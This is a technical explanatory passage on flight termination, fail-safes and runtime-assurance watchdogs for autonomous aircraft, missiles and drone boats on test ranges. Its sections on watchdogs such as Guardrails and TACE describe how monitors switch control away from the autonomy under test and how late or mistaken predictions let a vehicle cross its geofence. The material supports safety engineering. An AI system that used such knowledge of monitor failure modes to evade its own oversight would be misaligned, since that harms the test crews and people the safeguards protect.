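Cross-strapping also makes the fail-safe less likely to act when it should. Suppose each receiver has a one-in-100 chance of missing a loss of signal and continuing to send its inhibit signal. If either receiver could trigger the fail-safe alone, the vehicle would fly on only if both missed the loss, a chance of one in 10,000. With cross-strapping, it flies on if either one misses the loss, a chance of about one in 50.

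For people on the ground, failing to terminate is much worse than terminating wrongly. In the earlier example, a jet that escaped and crashed in the countryside caused an average of 0.01 casualties. A jet terminated over a range with one unprotected person per 10 square kilometers would cause an average of 10<sup>−5</sup>, so 1,000 wrongful terminations there would harm as many people as one escape.

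The program could not afford a wrongful termination rate near 2 × 10<sup>−3</sup> per flight. At that rate, it would have an 18 percent chance of losing at least one aircraft in 100 flights. With aircraft worth $45 million each, the average loss would be $90,000 per flight, compared with $45 at a rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>.

The Range Commanders Council allows a fail-safe that may sometimes destroy a healthy vehicle. The program must estimate how often this could happen, keep the risk to people within the limits in document 321, and accept the risk to its mission, as it must for any inadvertent termination. These conditions favor public safety over saving the vehicle, which is reasonable when the range has cleared the ground below. The balance may differ for a fielded weapon, since an enemy could trigger the fail-safe by jamming the link.

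A program can reduce both risks with better antenna coverage and more reliable receivers. Changing the timer or the number of receivers that must agree mainly lowers one risk by raising the other. The range safety office should therefore assess the two probabilities together. A low rate of wrongful termination doesn't show that a fail-safe works, because one that never acted would have a rate of zero.

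### Uplinks for vehicles that fly themselves

The effect of a lost link depends on whether the vehicle has an autopilot. If a remotely piloted vehicle has none, the Range Commanders Council requires that losing the control link make it unstable, so that it falls inside the cleared area. An autopilot removes this safeguard because it can keep the vehicle level and on course after the operator loses contact.

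The standard way to terminate the flight of an autonomously piloted vehicle, one that flies without continuous commands from an operator, is a radio uplink used only for that purpose. This uplink must be one of at least two ways to end the flight. If the uplink fails, the vehicle must enter a state that keeps it inside the cleared area.

Such vehicles are already flying on US ranges. On August 5, 2025, the company Shield AI flew two BQM-177A target drones with AI-based autonomy at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A target* (2025). A drone like this might continue its mission normally after losing its termination uplink, so its flight path would not show that the range could no longer stop it. The range would need the receiver's status data to detect the lost link and the fail-safe to contain the drone.

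The rule does not require the flight to end when the uplink is lost. A program could propose that the aircraft circle over empty ground until the signal returns, which would save many aircraft that would otherwise be lost to brief interruptions. But circling is safe only if the software controlling it works, and the autonomy under test is not yet proven. A range could allow a short period of circling under a separate, proven autopilot, with a fail-safe timer that ends the flight if the link does not return. A vehicle meant to fly beyond radio line of sight needs a relay or an on-board unit that can terminate the flight without a command from the ground.

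The Council also describes a fail-safe that acts only when both the operator's control link and the termination uplink have failed. This would avoid destroying an aircraft that the operator can still control, but the Council warns designers to look for faults that could hide the loss of the control link. For example, the flight computer might freeze and keep reporting that the link is working, so the fail-safe would not act even if both links had failed.

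The rule is stricter for autonomously piloted vehicles because loss of the dedicated uplink must be enough to trigger a response that keeps the vehicle inside the cleared area. The receiver should therefore detect the loss itself and trigger the fail-safe without using data from the autonomous system under test.

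## Letting an on-board computer decide to terminate

An autonomous flight termination system does not need a radio command, so it can stop a vehicle that has flown beyond the reach of every ground transmitter. Weapons that can fly that far are now in flight tests. *First Release Of USAF’s New HACM Hypersonic Cruise Missile Has Happened* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported the first release of the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, over a range in Australia. Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

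### Testing beyond the radio horizon

Ground stations lose contact with a vehicle when it drops below the radio horizon, which Agte and colleagues say is typically 40 to 60 km away. A cruise missile flying 50 m above the sea goes out of view of an antenna at the same height after about 58 km, or less than four minutes at 250 m/s. A missile flying at 20 km stays in view for about 600 km, but at 1,500 m/s it covers that distance in less than seven minutes.

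To keep command destruct available beyond the horizon, the range has to relay the signal. Agte and colleagues compare five ways to do so.

| Relay | Advantage | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Signals scattered by the lower atmosphere | Need no aircraft or satellite | Lose 120 to 155 decibels on some 100 km paths and often fade deeply |
| Shortwave radio reflected from the upper atmosphere | Can cross a continent | Reliability changes within minutes or hours |
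| Relay aircraft | Less signal loss and delay than with distant ground stations | Need crews, refueling and coordination of flights and frequencies |
| Geostationary satellites | Broad, continuous coverage | Add at least 0.24 seconds each time a signal goes up and down |
| Satellites in low orbit | Delays of tens of milliseconds | Reliable handover between satellites and certification for range safety are unsettled |

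Delay is a weak objection to satellites, though Agte and colleagues count it among the reasons to avoid relays. Sending both the tracking data and the command through a geostationary satellite adds about half a second, during which a missile at 1,500 m/s travels 720 m. The missile travels 4.5 km in the three seconds allowed earlier for the officer's decision. Unreliable links are a more serious problem, because a long fade could trigger the fail-safe and destroy a healthy missile.

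### Inside the unit

Before the flight, analysts encode the flight limits in a data file. The file carries a digital signature, which lets the unit reject an altered or corrupted copy.

During the flight, the unit tracks the vehicle in two main ways. A satellite receiver calculates position from GPS or similar signals. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, from which the unit works out how far the vehicle has moved from a known starting point. Inertial tracking needs no outside signal, but its errors grow with time. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration, about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 18 m after one minute and 450 m after five. Satellite positions do not drift this way, but jamming can block the signals. Some units also have a barometric altimeter to check the height.

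The software then combines the measurements, commonly with a method called an extended Kalman filter. The filter predicts the vehicle's position from its last known motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. It gives more weight to measurements with smaller expected errors. In the simplest case, with two independent measurements x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> whose errors have standard deviations σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub>, the combined estimate is

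x = (x<sub>1</sub>/σ<sub>1</sub>² + x<sub>2</sub>/σ<sub>2</sub>²) / (1/σ<sub>1</sub>² + 1/σ<sub>2</sub>²)

Suppose the satellite receiver puts a missile 100.000 km from its launch point, with a standard deviation of 10 m, and the inertial sensors put it at 100.060 km, with a standard deviation of 30 m. The satellite measurement gets 90 percent of the weight, and the combined estimate is 100.006 km.

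The 60 m gap is not concerning, because the difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation of 32 m. If the measurements were 8 km apart, the formula would still produce an answer, but it would be inconsistent with both. The software must therefore compare the measurements before combining them.

Next, the unit compares the vehicle's position, or its predicted impact point, with the stored limits. Cherry and Russett describe the Space Force's software for this task in *Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) Operational Release (OR) Comparison*. The software's third release can calculate the impact point with or without accounting for air resistance.

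Arming logic prevents the unit from acting too early, for example while a missile is still attached to its aircraft. If the unit arms itself after the vehicle starts moving, the Range Commanders Council lets it wait for no more than three independent events, such as separation from the launcher. These events may not depend on the guidance computer unless that computer meets the same standards as the termination system. If they depended on a computer that didn't, a fault in the autonomy under test could leave the termination system switched off.

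If the vehicle breaks a rule once the unit is armed, the unit sends the termination command through two separate circuits to the devices that end the flight.

### Rules for an imagined flight

Suppose a missile cruises over the sea at 1,500 m/s and a height of 20 km. Without air resistance, it would fall for 64 seconds and land 96 km ahead. On the planned route, its predicted impact point stays 20 km from the limit line on either side. The hardest turn the missile can make, at 3g, would move the impact point across those 20 km in about 10 seconds. The unit could use the following rules:

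1. Ignore a tracking source while its data imply an impossible movement.
2. If both sources are valid and their predicted impact points are within 1 km of each other, combine the data. Terminate if the combined impact point is outside the limits.
3. If both sources are valid but their impact points are farther apart, terminate if either point is outside the limits. Otherwise, start a 10-second timer and terminate if the sources still disagree when it runs out.
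4. If only one source is valid, use it alone.
5. If neither source is valid, start the timer and terminate if neither has recovered when it runs out.
6. Disable the termination system once the missile has crossed a "gate", a line 900 km along the route, and has used up its fuel.

The last rule has two conditions because the Range Commanders Council requires at least two before a system may disable itself in flight. The vehicle must also be unable to reach a protected area by the time the system disables itself. The 10-second timer is suitable only near the planned route, so a real rule set would shorten it as the impact point approached a limit.

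Two minutes into the flight, the position from the satellite receiver jumps 8 km sideways in a tenth of a second. The missile could have moved only 150 m in that time, so the unit ignores the receiver and continues with inertial tracking.

A gradual error is harder to diagnose. Suppose the two sources' measurements of the missile's sideways speed drift 50 m/s apart. Both speeds are plausible, but over a 64-second fall they put the impact points 3.2 km apart. If both points are inside the limits, the unit starts the timer, and the flight continues if the sources agree again within 10 seconds. If one point is 1 km inside the line and the other is 2.2 km outside, the unit terminates the flight at once.

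The unit cannot determine which source is right, so it may destroy a healthy missile. Requiring both sources to show a violation would spare that missile, but one faulty source could then keep the unit from stopping a missile that was off course.

When the two required sources disagree, a third could break the tie. The Range Commanders Council allows the unit to use the vehicle's own guidance data as a third source, and the range decides case by case how much weight to give it. In a test of an autonomous weapon, however, the weapon's guidance and the unit's satellite receiver could both rely on the same false signal and outvote the correct inertial data.

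### What the standard requires

An autonomous system needs specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range before it may replace command destruct. A missile that has flown with such a system at Point Mugu would need new approval to fly at White Sands. The autonomous system can also supplement command destruct, so that the officer can still terminate the flight while the vehicle is in radio range.

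The Range Commanders Council requires at least two adequate and independent tracking sources. If one of them is an inertial system shared with the vehicle, the program must check it against an independent source after every critical event in the flight. Under the standard solution, tracking may drop out for no more than three seconds. In that time, a 3g turn could move the impact point in the example almost 6 km sideways. The limit is negotiable, and a range would have good reason to ask for a shorter one if a fast missile had to fly close to a boundary.

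Redundant units must not share any credible software fault. Two units with the same software protect against a broken part but not against an error in the code, since both would make the same mistake. The Council accepts compliance with its software safety rules or an equivalent standard instead of requiring two different programs. It also suggests a separate circuit that terminates the flight if the processors stop working normally. This circuit would catch a frozen processor, but probably not one that was running normally and producing wrong answers.

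These software rules are fairly recent. The 2014 edition of the standard relied on other documents for software requirements, and the committee was still discussing whether to add its own when NASA published *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy*.

The whole system, including its tracking, must be testable in its final flight configuration. Range staff must also be able to verify remotely that the unit contains the right software and data. The 2025 edition added telemetry requirements for autonomous systems, including the position and velocity from each tracking source and the data behind each safety decision. After a termination, investigators can use these records to find out which rule the unit applied and whether the data were correct.

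### Adoption for space launches

NASA flew its first test unit from White Sands on April 5, 2006, aboard a small two-stage research rocket, known as a sounding rocket. According to Agte and colleagues, the unit had two processors and two GPS receivers. Both receivers used the same satellites, so jamming could have blocked both at once.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* describes how NASA and the Florida company Sagrad then developed a unit that any launch company could use. They asked companies about the vibration and temperatures on their vehicles so that one design would suit them all.

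On February 19, 2017, a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to launch from the Air Force's ranges with an autonomous termination system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. General Jay Raymond, who led Air Force Space Command, expected the system to save time and money by reducing the need for radars and telemetry. The magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* later reported that launches from Cape Canaveral with these systems could proceed without about a dozen facilities across the base.

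The Air Force at first expected all its certified launch providers to switch by the end of 2023, according to Inside Defense. The date later moved to October 1, 2025, and Vandenberg Space Force Base says space launch users of the Eastern and Western Ranges "must transition" by then.

Some space launches still use command destruct, however. On April 1, 2026, six months after the deadline, NASA's crewed Artemis II mission relied on engineers who could send a destruct signal from the ground, according to KTVU's *Artemis II* (2026). A communication problem with that system took about 15 minutes to resolve on launch day.

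### Progress in missile testing

Missile programs have been slower to adopt autonomous flight termination systems. In 2020, the Navy sought a prototype, with a budget of $6.5 million, to make hypersonic flight tests cheaper, according to Inside Defense. On October 20, 2021, two sounding rockets carried units made by General Atomics in a test campaign for the Navy and Army hypersonic programs, according to Seapower's *General Atomics Demonstrates Autonomous Flight Termination Units* (2022).

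L3Harris (2023) announced that it would develop a common telemetry and termination system for the Defense Department's air-launched weapons, with autonomous operation as an option. CAES's *Autonomous Flight Termination Unit Successfully Launched During Live Hypersonic Flight Test* (2024) reports a successful flight on a hypersonic test vehicle. Both companies are describing their own products, and a successful flight does not show that a range would trust the unit to replace command destruct.

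*Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a Navy test on September 13, 2025, for which the team installed a missile's telemetry and autonomous termination equipment on a crewed NASA aircraft. The termination unit came from Sagrad and used the Space Force's software. The team loaded rules under which it would terminate after a boundary violation or a prolonged loss of GPS, and disable itself after crossing a gate.

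The crew then flew across virtual boundaries, and the team simulated a loss of GPS. The unit issued the correct commands and disabled itself at the gate. The test cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods. It showed that the rules and data connections worked in flight, but an aircraft cannot reproduce the speed, acceleration and vibration of a missile, so the unit would still have to pass qualification tests for those conditions.

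In March 2026, Agte and colleagues wrote that the military had not yet widely adopted autonomous termination systems. More than nine years after the SpaceX launch, the Navy, Army and Air Force still seem to rely mainly on command destruct for missile tests.

Part of the reason is that a program manager who adopts a new termination system makes the missile's whole test plan depend on it. Agte and colleagues observe that the older technology is the easier choice even when the new one is equally mature. An autonomous system also replaces work on the range's radars and relays with work to qualify the unit and its software. A missile program with a few dozen test shots can't spread that work over as many flights as a company that launches the same rocket every week.

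### Fixed rules and human judgment

When an on-board computer terminates a flight, people have already made the important choices. Analysts and range safety staff decide where the limits are, how long the timers run and what the computer does when the data conflict. They have more time to think than an officer at a console, but they have to decide without knowing what will go wrong.

An officer can use information that the rules do not cover. If a fishing boat enters the area where debris would fall, the officer might wait a few seconds for the missile to pass it. An officer could also let an off-course rocket like the 2018 Ariane 5 keep flying if the risk was acceptable, while an on-board unit with limits drawn around the planned course might destroy it.

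Whether a computer or a person decides to terminate a flight matters most when people are aboard. *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (NASA, 2024) explains that NASA must add to the ranges' requirements for crewed missions. The agency's concerns include whether people should be able to command or override the system and how to delay destruction until the crew has escaped. A missile has no crew, so the case for an override is much weaker.

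Human judgment is also less useful when there is little time, and human involvement does not prevent every mistaken termination. An on-board unit without a command receiver could not have received the stray commands that brought down the Global Hawk in 1999, but false tracking data or a wrong boundary in its data file could still cause it to terminate a flight by mistake.

The main argument for trusting the computer is that engineers can check fixed rules far more thoroughly than learned behavior. The six rules above depend on nine yes-or-no conditions: whether each source is valid, whether the sources agree, whether each impact point and the combined point are outside the limits, whether the timer has run out, whether the missile has crossed the gate, and whether its fuel is gone. These conditions have at most 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations, so engineers can write down the correct action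 for each.

Software that has learned to fly using a camera may have far more possible inputs. Even a 100-by-100 image made only of black and white pixels has 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them, and the software has no written rules to check the results against.

Checking all 512 combinations would show that the logic is correct, but not that the whole system works. Speed, position and time vary continuously, and the calculations or boundary coordinates could contain mistakes. Manufacturers therefore run the software in simulations, with and without the real hardware, and sometimes use mathematical proofs. Vandenberg also has a process, with its own test cases, for validating the data file that each mission loads.

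Errors can survive all this checking. Cherry and Russett recommend the third release of the Space Force's software partly because it corrects errors and deficiencies in the first two. With fixed rules, engineers can at least trace an error to a particular line of code or data, correct it and repeat every earlier test. Retraining a learned system to fix one error could unintentionally change its behavior in other situations.

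The third release also adds user-defined calculations and more efficient moving boundaries, and it can use data from the vehicle. These features could prevent some unnecessary terminations, but each adds more to check, and data from the vehicle may be wrong for the same reason the vehicle is off course. For a test of an autonomous weapon, a range would probably do better without them.

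## Keeping the autonomy within bounds before termination is needed

Termination destroys the aircraft and ends the test, so test teams use other safeguards first. If the autonomy under test steers the aircraft toward the edge of the range, separate software may turn it back, or a remote operator or onboard pilot may take over. The range safety officer needs the flight termination system only if these safeguards fail or act too late.

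### Geofences, return-home routines and human pilots

A geofence is a boundary stored as coordinates in software. It can enclose the area where an aircraft may fly or surround a place it must avoid. Its effect depends on the action linked to it. The Navy's Atlantic Test Range in Maryland wanted a geofence for drones crossing a corridor between two areas of restricted airspace, without adding another computer to the aircraft. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting ground display, which helped the operator keep the drone inside the corridor. A geofence like this works only with an attentive operator and a working control link.

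According to the Range Commanders Council, a return-home (or "fly home") routine must keep the aircraft within altitude limits and boundaries when the control link fails. Outside restricted airspace, the routine must not increase the risk to other aircraft or people on the ground. Flying straight home could break these rules, for example on an L-shaped range, where the shortest path from one arm to the other crosses land outside the range. The routine also does nothing if the autonomy sets a bad heading while the link is working.

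A remote operator can handle situations that no rule covers, but must first notice the problem and have a working radio link. A safety pilot on board needs no link and can feel when the aircraft is flying abnormally, but is one more person at risk. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a planned flight test, treats the safety pilot as the last line of safety. The plan left extra space between the two aircraft so that a pilot in either one could recover if the test exceeded its limits.

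### How a watchdog takes control

A watchdog is separate software, or a person, that takes control from the autonomy under test before termination is needed. Engineers call the software version runtime assurance. It checks the autonomy's behavior during the flight and replaces its commands when necessary. Engineers use this approach instead of trying to prove beforehand that the autonomy will never make a dangerous choice.

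The usual design, called Simplex, has a complex main controller, a simpler backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers concentrate on verifying the backup and the monitor. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Another example is the system that prevents fighters from flying into the ground. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

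In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), a monitor switches controllers if the system could leave its safe region before the next check. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) summarizes Costello and Xu's similar proposal for naval aircraft. Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state and switches to deterministic guidance if the aircraft would leave the conditions cleared for autonomous flight.

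Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove about the backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe, which allows a more capable backup, such as another neural network. In their simulations, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands to groups of F-16s, but the checks prevented collisions. A backup that makes a simple turn is still easier for a range safety office to review, and either approach fails if the monitor predicts the aircraft's motion wrongly.

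### Working through a switching rule

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a watchdog called Guardrails. Its backup maneuver is a level 180-degree turn away from the geofence. The radius of such a turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where V is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle.

Suppose a jet is flying straight at a geofence at 250 m/s, and the backup turn uses a 60-degree bank. The turn's radius is about 3,680 m, which is how much closer the jet gets to the geofence before it is flying parallel to it. Rolling into the turn takes 2 seconds, or 500 m. The test team also wants 500 m to spare, so the recovery needs 4,680 m.

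A simple watchdog could repeat these steps once a second:

1. Measure the jet's position, speed and heading.
2. Predict its path if the autonomy keeps control for one more second and the backup turn starts then.
3. If the whole path stays at least 500 m inside the geofence, leave the autonomy in control.
4. Otherwise, switch to the backup now.

At 5,000 m from the geofence, another second of flight would leave 4,750 m, which is enough, so the autonomy keeps control. At the next check, another second would leave only 4,500 m, which is too little, so the watchdog switches. The jet comes within about 570 m of the geofence before turning away.

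The distance depends on the heading. A jet approaching the geofence at an angle of 30 degrees needs only about 1,240 m, including the 500 m margin, so the autonomy can fly it much closer to the edge.

The table shows what happens to the jet flying straight at the geofence if the watchdog's timing or prediction is wrong.

| Situation | Jet's closest point to the geofence |
|---|---:|
| Switch on time | 570 m inside |
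| Switch 3 seconds late | 180 m outside |
| Switch on time, with a 30 m/s tailwind that the prediction ignores | About 200 m outside |
| Switch on time, but the jet is flying at 300 m/s instead of 250 | About 1.1 km outside |
| Switch 10 seconds early | About 3.1 km inside |

Switching too early endangers nobody, but it leaves less room for the test. If the watchdog switched 5 km from the edge regardless of heading, the autonomy could use only 56 percent of a 40 km by 40 km range. The team would also see less of what the autonomy does on its own.

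The geofence has to be well inside the termination limit line too. In the earlier example, a jet at a height of 10 km had a predicted impact point 11 km ahead of it. If the geofence and the limit line were in the same place, the range safety officer would terminate the flight more than 6 km before the watchdog would act. During the recovery turn, the impact point goes about 7.6 km past the geofence, so the limit line must be at least that far outside it. At a height of 1 km, about 900 m would be enough. A team that flies high on a small range may therefore not have room for both a useful watchdog and a useful test area.

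### Testing Guardrails on a fighter

Guardrails does not switch all at once. It predicts the backup maneuver, finds the smallest safety margin h along the predicted path, and gives the backup a share of control

λ = e<sup>−βh</sup>

where β sets how sharply the share rises as the margin shrinks. If h is in seconds and β is 0.5 per second, the backup has 14 percent of the control with 4 seconds to spare, 61 percent with 1 second and all of it with none.

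Engineers tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. In the geofence test, Guardrails turned the jet parallel to the boundary and kept it parallel while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the boundary. In later tests, it enforced a geofence, an altitude floor and a 4 g limit at the same time.

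Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights. Its geofence and altitude limits held, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than modeled. The model also did not include wind. Near the altitude floor, Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary, and the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

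A hostile pilot is a demanding test, but 14 successes show only that reliability is at least about 0.81 at 95 percent confidence, even assuming the trials were equally difficult. The tests also did not include an AI pilot. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related watchdog supervised a neural network flying a simulated X-62A. The watchdog prevented violations after engineers tuned its settings.

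### The TACE watchdog

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments) for test ranges. It sits between the computer running the autonomy and the aircraft's autopilot, and normally passes on the autonomy's commands. If the aircraft breaks a limit, TACE blocks those commands and sends its own.

TACE also feeds simulated aircraft and targets to the autonomy, so a team can create a dangerous situation without risking a second aircraft. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) explains that the watchdog runs on board and doesn't need a ground link. While the link is available, the test director or range safety officer can change the limits or add no-go areas during the flight.

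For tests at Edwards, engineers put TACE on a small hand-launched drone called the Lynx. The autonomy and the watchdog ran on separate processors so that a crash in one would not stop the other. Lutz and colleagues report ten test scenarios covering four kinds of violation: flying too close to another aircraft, losing the link, exceeding an aircraft limit such as maximum bank angle, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, two drones searched for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it and the other came to help, they got too close together, so the watchdogs made both abandon the search and fly to separate holding points.

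In February 2019, the Air Force flew TACE on a Lynx drone for three days. TACE turned the drone back as it approached a virtual border (Thuloweit, 2019, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*). That July, the same test unit moved to a 12-foot jet capable of about 250 knots, compared with 30 knots for the earlier aircraft. The unit planned to let the autonomy fly the jet out of bounds so that TACE could take it to a safe point (Casem, 2019, *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*).

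At a given bank angle, an aircraft's turning radius grows with the square of its speed, so an aircraft flying at 250 knots needs about 70 times as much room to turn as one flying at 30 knots. A rule that triggers only when the aircraft crosses the boundary may be good enough for the Lynx, but a jet needs either a predictive rule or a boundary drawn much farther in.

Watchdog software can also contain mistakes. *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* (Lowman and Van Besien, 2017) describes an early simulation in which none of the watchdog's defined states applied to the situation, so the watchdog gave no useful command and the simulated aircraft drifted. The paper proposes using automated proofs to check that at least one valid state always applies. In another simulation, one aircraft chased a second, and both repeatedly crossed the boundary and came back. Requiring a person to approve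 each return to autonomous flight would prevent some of these crossings, and the TACE design gives the test director that role.

Scheidt and colleagues wrote that TACE provides "guaranteed safe testing", which is too strong because TACE may have errors of its own and relies on the aircraft's telemetry and autopilot. A patent, Scheidt (2016), *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments*, describes a watchdog with its own navigation equipment and radio. The separate equipment would protect the watchdog from a navigation error in the aircraft, but the watchdog would still need a working autopilot to carry out its commands. A range therefore cannot count TACE as an independent termination system.

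### AI pilots with safety pilots on board

Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI software flew the X-62A on 21 test flights for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force Test Pilot School. The team started with defensive maneuvers and went on to mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Two pilots in the X-62A monitored the software. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to take over.

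According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the pilots could disengage the AI independently. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the record covers many versions, most of which probably flew only once or a few times. DARPA (2023) said that the first flights had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulations, which is a reason to keep a safety pilot even after a new version does well in simulation.

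A safety pilot cannot prevent every accident. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 mph. At that speed, an aircraft covers that distance in just over a second, less than the 3 seconds allowed earlier for a range safety officer to decide. If the AI had turned toward the other aircraft at the closest point, the pilots might not have had time to react. Their safety depended on the minimum distance and the gradual buildup to harder maneuvers as well as the disengage switch.

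The X-62A has continued to fly with these safeguards. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in it in May 2024, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to Flight International. In April 2026, AI software using live data from an infrared sensor intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). By July, the Air Force and DARPA were also testing F-16s modified for AI control, with people supervising the software (*DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, 2026).

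### Aircraft with nobody on board

Without a cockpit, the team must rely on remote operators and software. In August 2025, two BQM-177A targets, which normally imitate anti-ship missiles, flew at Point Mugu with Shield AI's software. Scott's *USN demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A subsonic target* reports that one target tested updated control laws and the other added autonomous behaviors. According to Shield AI, the test also demonstrated handing over control. A watchdog can take control from the autonomy only if this handover works in flight, and one day of testing cannot show how often it would fail.

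The backup controller matters as much as the watchdog, as the April 2026 crash of a YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft shows. The type had first flown in August 2025. The autopilot that caused the crash was a new, high-performance design made for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A watchdog like TACE would probably not have prevented the crash, because it would have sent its commands through the faulty autopilot. A backup controller also needs its own flight record before a team can call it proven.

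The Air Force awarded the program's first production contracts about ten weeks after the crash (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). By September, the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). These flights put pilots close to the drone, so each fighter needs its own protected area, as a chase plane does.

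In its first weapon shot, the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). With a digital target, no real aircraft has to be in the missile's path, but testers still have to clear the ground where the missile will fall.

### Stopping an uncrewed boat

A boat does not fall when its engine stops, so the equivalent of flight termination is to cut the engine. This keeps a runaway boat from reaching a harbor or beach at speed. Trials off California in 2025 showed that a stopped boat can still be dangerous, though cutting the engine looks much safer than bringing down an aircraft.

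Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test the month before. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies. In a separate test weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water but was rescued.

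The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that during another Navy exercise that May, more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril software rejected their commands and idled as a fail-safe. The stationary boats were a hazard to other vessels, and sailors warned afterward of a potential loss of life.

In the May exercise, the fail-safe worked as its designers intended, but stopping the boat was safe only if no other vessel was approaching. If a boat stops, another following 150 m behind at 15 m/s (about 29 knots) has 10 seconds to avoid it. A stopped boat would also drift about 22 km in 12 hours in a current of 0.5 m/s, possibly into a shipping lane or out of the test area.

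A range could reduce these dangers by spacing the boats farther apart and having each one broadcast its position and show lights when it stops. The other boats need a watchdog that treats a stopped boat as an obstacle, and the range needs crewed boats ready to recover it. To guard against another towing accident, the crew should be able to physically disconnect a drone boat's propulsion before anyone approaches the boat, because a software command to stay in neutral may fail along with the rest of the software.

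### Which layers stay in the fielded weapon

Some of these layers are part of the vehicle and can stay in the version issued to forces. Others depend on the range or on equipment that the test team adds.

| Layer | In the fielded weapon |
|---|---|
| Geofence | Can stay, but needs new boundaries for each mission |
| Return-home routine | Can stay, though jamming could trigger it |
| Remote operator | Can stay wherever the control link works |
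| Watchdog for altitude, g-force or collision with the ground | Can stay, because these limits also apply in combat |
| TACE computer, ground station and simulated targets | Mainly test equipment |
| Safety pilot on board | Test only, if the fielded aircraft has no cockpit |
| Automatic engine stop on a boat | Can stay, but an enemy could capture or destroy the stopped boat |

British military rules already require some of these layers outside testing. *RA 2320*, a regulation for remotely piloted aircraft, says that a pilot should be able to intervene immediately at any stage of automated flight. Where that is impossible, commanders should specify other measures, such as lost-link procedures. Their orders should also cover recovery routes, emergency landing places and flight termination.

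Lutz and colleagues suggest that TACE could be a foundation for safeguards in fielded weapons as well as in tests. The switching logic could probably carry over, but its boundaries would be harder to choose. An aircraft that turns back from the edge of a range flies toward ground that staff have cleared, while in combat the same turn might take it toward friendly forces or a town.

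## Finding out which safeguards remain in combat

Destroying a straying vehicle works as a last resort on a test range because the range has prepared for it, but few of those preparations carry over to war.

### What the range provides

| On the range | In combat | Effect on termination |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have cleared the ground below | Residents or friendly troops may be underneath | Can be unsafe |
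| A tested radio link covers the whole flight | Distance, terrain or jamming may break the link | Can be impossible |
| Radar or another independent source tracks the vehicle | The side that launched the weapon may know only what the weapon reports | Nobody may know when to act |
| Nobody is trying to interfere | An enemy may jam the link or imitate a command | Can destroy healthy weapons |
| The range safety officer has no stake in the mission | The commander who ordered the attack decides | May come too late |
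| Losing the vehicle costs money and test data | Losing it may leave people undefended | Can cost lives |
| The warhead is often inert or absent | The warhead is live | Can be unsafe |

Losing one of these conditions can rule out termination. Suppose an armed jet behaves oddly over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometer, all in the open. If the jet falls intact and its warhead does not explode, it hits an area of about 100 square meters and causes 0.5 casualties on average. If the warhead explodes and injures everyone within 50 meters, the average rises to about 39.

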